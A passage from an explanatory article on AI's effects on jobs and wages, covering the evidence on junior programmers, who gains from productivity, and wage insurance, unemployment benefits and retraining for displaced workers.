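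Autor and Thompson expect the second effect for junior programmers, since AI now writes the basic code that used to be their main contribution. They predict lower starting pay and possibly more jobs. But the payroll records described earlier show fewer jobs and almost unchanged base pay for young workers in exposed occupations. Pay often adjusts slowly, so the prediction may still come true, but so far this looks more like a simple loss of jobs.

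### Sharing a small gain

A small saving pays for few new jobs. The customer-service company's $100,000 is enough for two and a half people at an agent's salary. If the AI system cost $100,000 instead of $1.5 million, the saving would be $1.5 million, enough for 37 people. (The AI supplier's spending supports jobs too, but that money used to support jobs when the agents spent it.)

A small saving also leaves little money to compensate the displaced workers. If the 40 agents each lose 15% of their pay, their combined loss is $240,000 a year, more than twice what the company saves.

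In the calculation with wide use and small savings, the economy as a whole gains more than displaced workers lose. Only about 2% of workers change occupation. If each loses 15% of their pay, their losses total about 0.2% of GDP, compared with a productivity gain of 0.7%. However, the owners of capital receive more than the whole gain, because their income rises by about 1.4% of GDP while lower wages cost workers in general about 0.7%. A government could compensate the people who change occupation by taxing away about a seventh of what the owners gain, or compensate all workers for lower wages as well by taxing away about three-fifths.

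Kinder doubts that politicians would do this. She points to fierce opposition to a proposed tax on billionaires in California, and to recent federal cuts in health coverage and food assistance for the poor. Autor and Thompson suggest giving every citizen a substantial share of the country's capital from birth. That would help even if AI added little wealth, because owners of capital would still gain. But spreading ownership widely would take decades, so the plan would do little for someone who loses a job in 2027.

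### Wage insurance, benefits and retraining

Wage insurance pays displaced workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference in wages. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American scheme that paid half the difference for up to two years to people who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Only people aged 50 or over qualified, so they could compare workers on either side of the age limit. According to Autor and Thompson, those who qualified returned to work about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. They didn't end up in worse jobs. The scheme paid for itself, because the government spent less on unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

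The result is impressive, but the scheme was small and suited people on ordinary pay. An agent whose pay fell from $40,000 to $34,000 would receive $3,000 a year. Each person could receive at most about $10,000 in total, which would replace only 3% of what Kinder's engineer loses in two years, and the former official's teaching job would pay too much to qualify. The scheme might also help less if many people used it at once, since some would find work sooner only by taking jobs that others would have got. Autor and Thompson would open wage insurance to anyone who loses a job involuntarily, so officials wouldn't have to decide whether AI caused the job loss.

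Longer unemployment benefits protect income but do little for careers. In Germany, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender found in 2012 that six extra months of benefits lengthened the time people spent out of work by less than a month. In Austria, Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber found in 2017 that nine extra weeks of benefits gave people time to find jobs that paid about 0.5% more, far too little to offset a loss of 10% to 20%. The money still matters a lot to people who can't borrow, and in most American states regular benefits run out after about six months.

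The evidence on retraining displaced workers is mixed, although Kinder calls it one of the worst-performing policies for them. In a large randomised trial of the main federal programmes, offering people money for training did not clearly raise their earnings within 30 months. But Hyman found in 2018 that workers who lost jobs to trade and received both retraining and longer benefits earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers whose applications failed, though the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. Retraining works only if employers want the new skill, which is harder to predict when AI improves every few months.

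These policies mostly help people who have lost a job. They would not reach many people affected by mid-quality AI if firms keep cutting back on hiring instead of laying people off. The German and telephone cases suggest that young people adapt better than older workers, but they need somewhere to learn. Autor and Thompson think apprenticeships, simulators and supervised placements like medical residencies could replace the junior jobs in which office workers used to gain experience.
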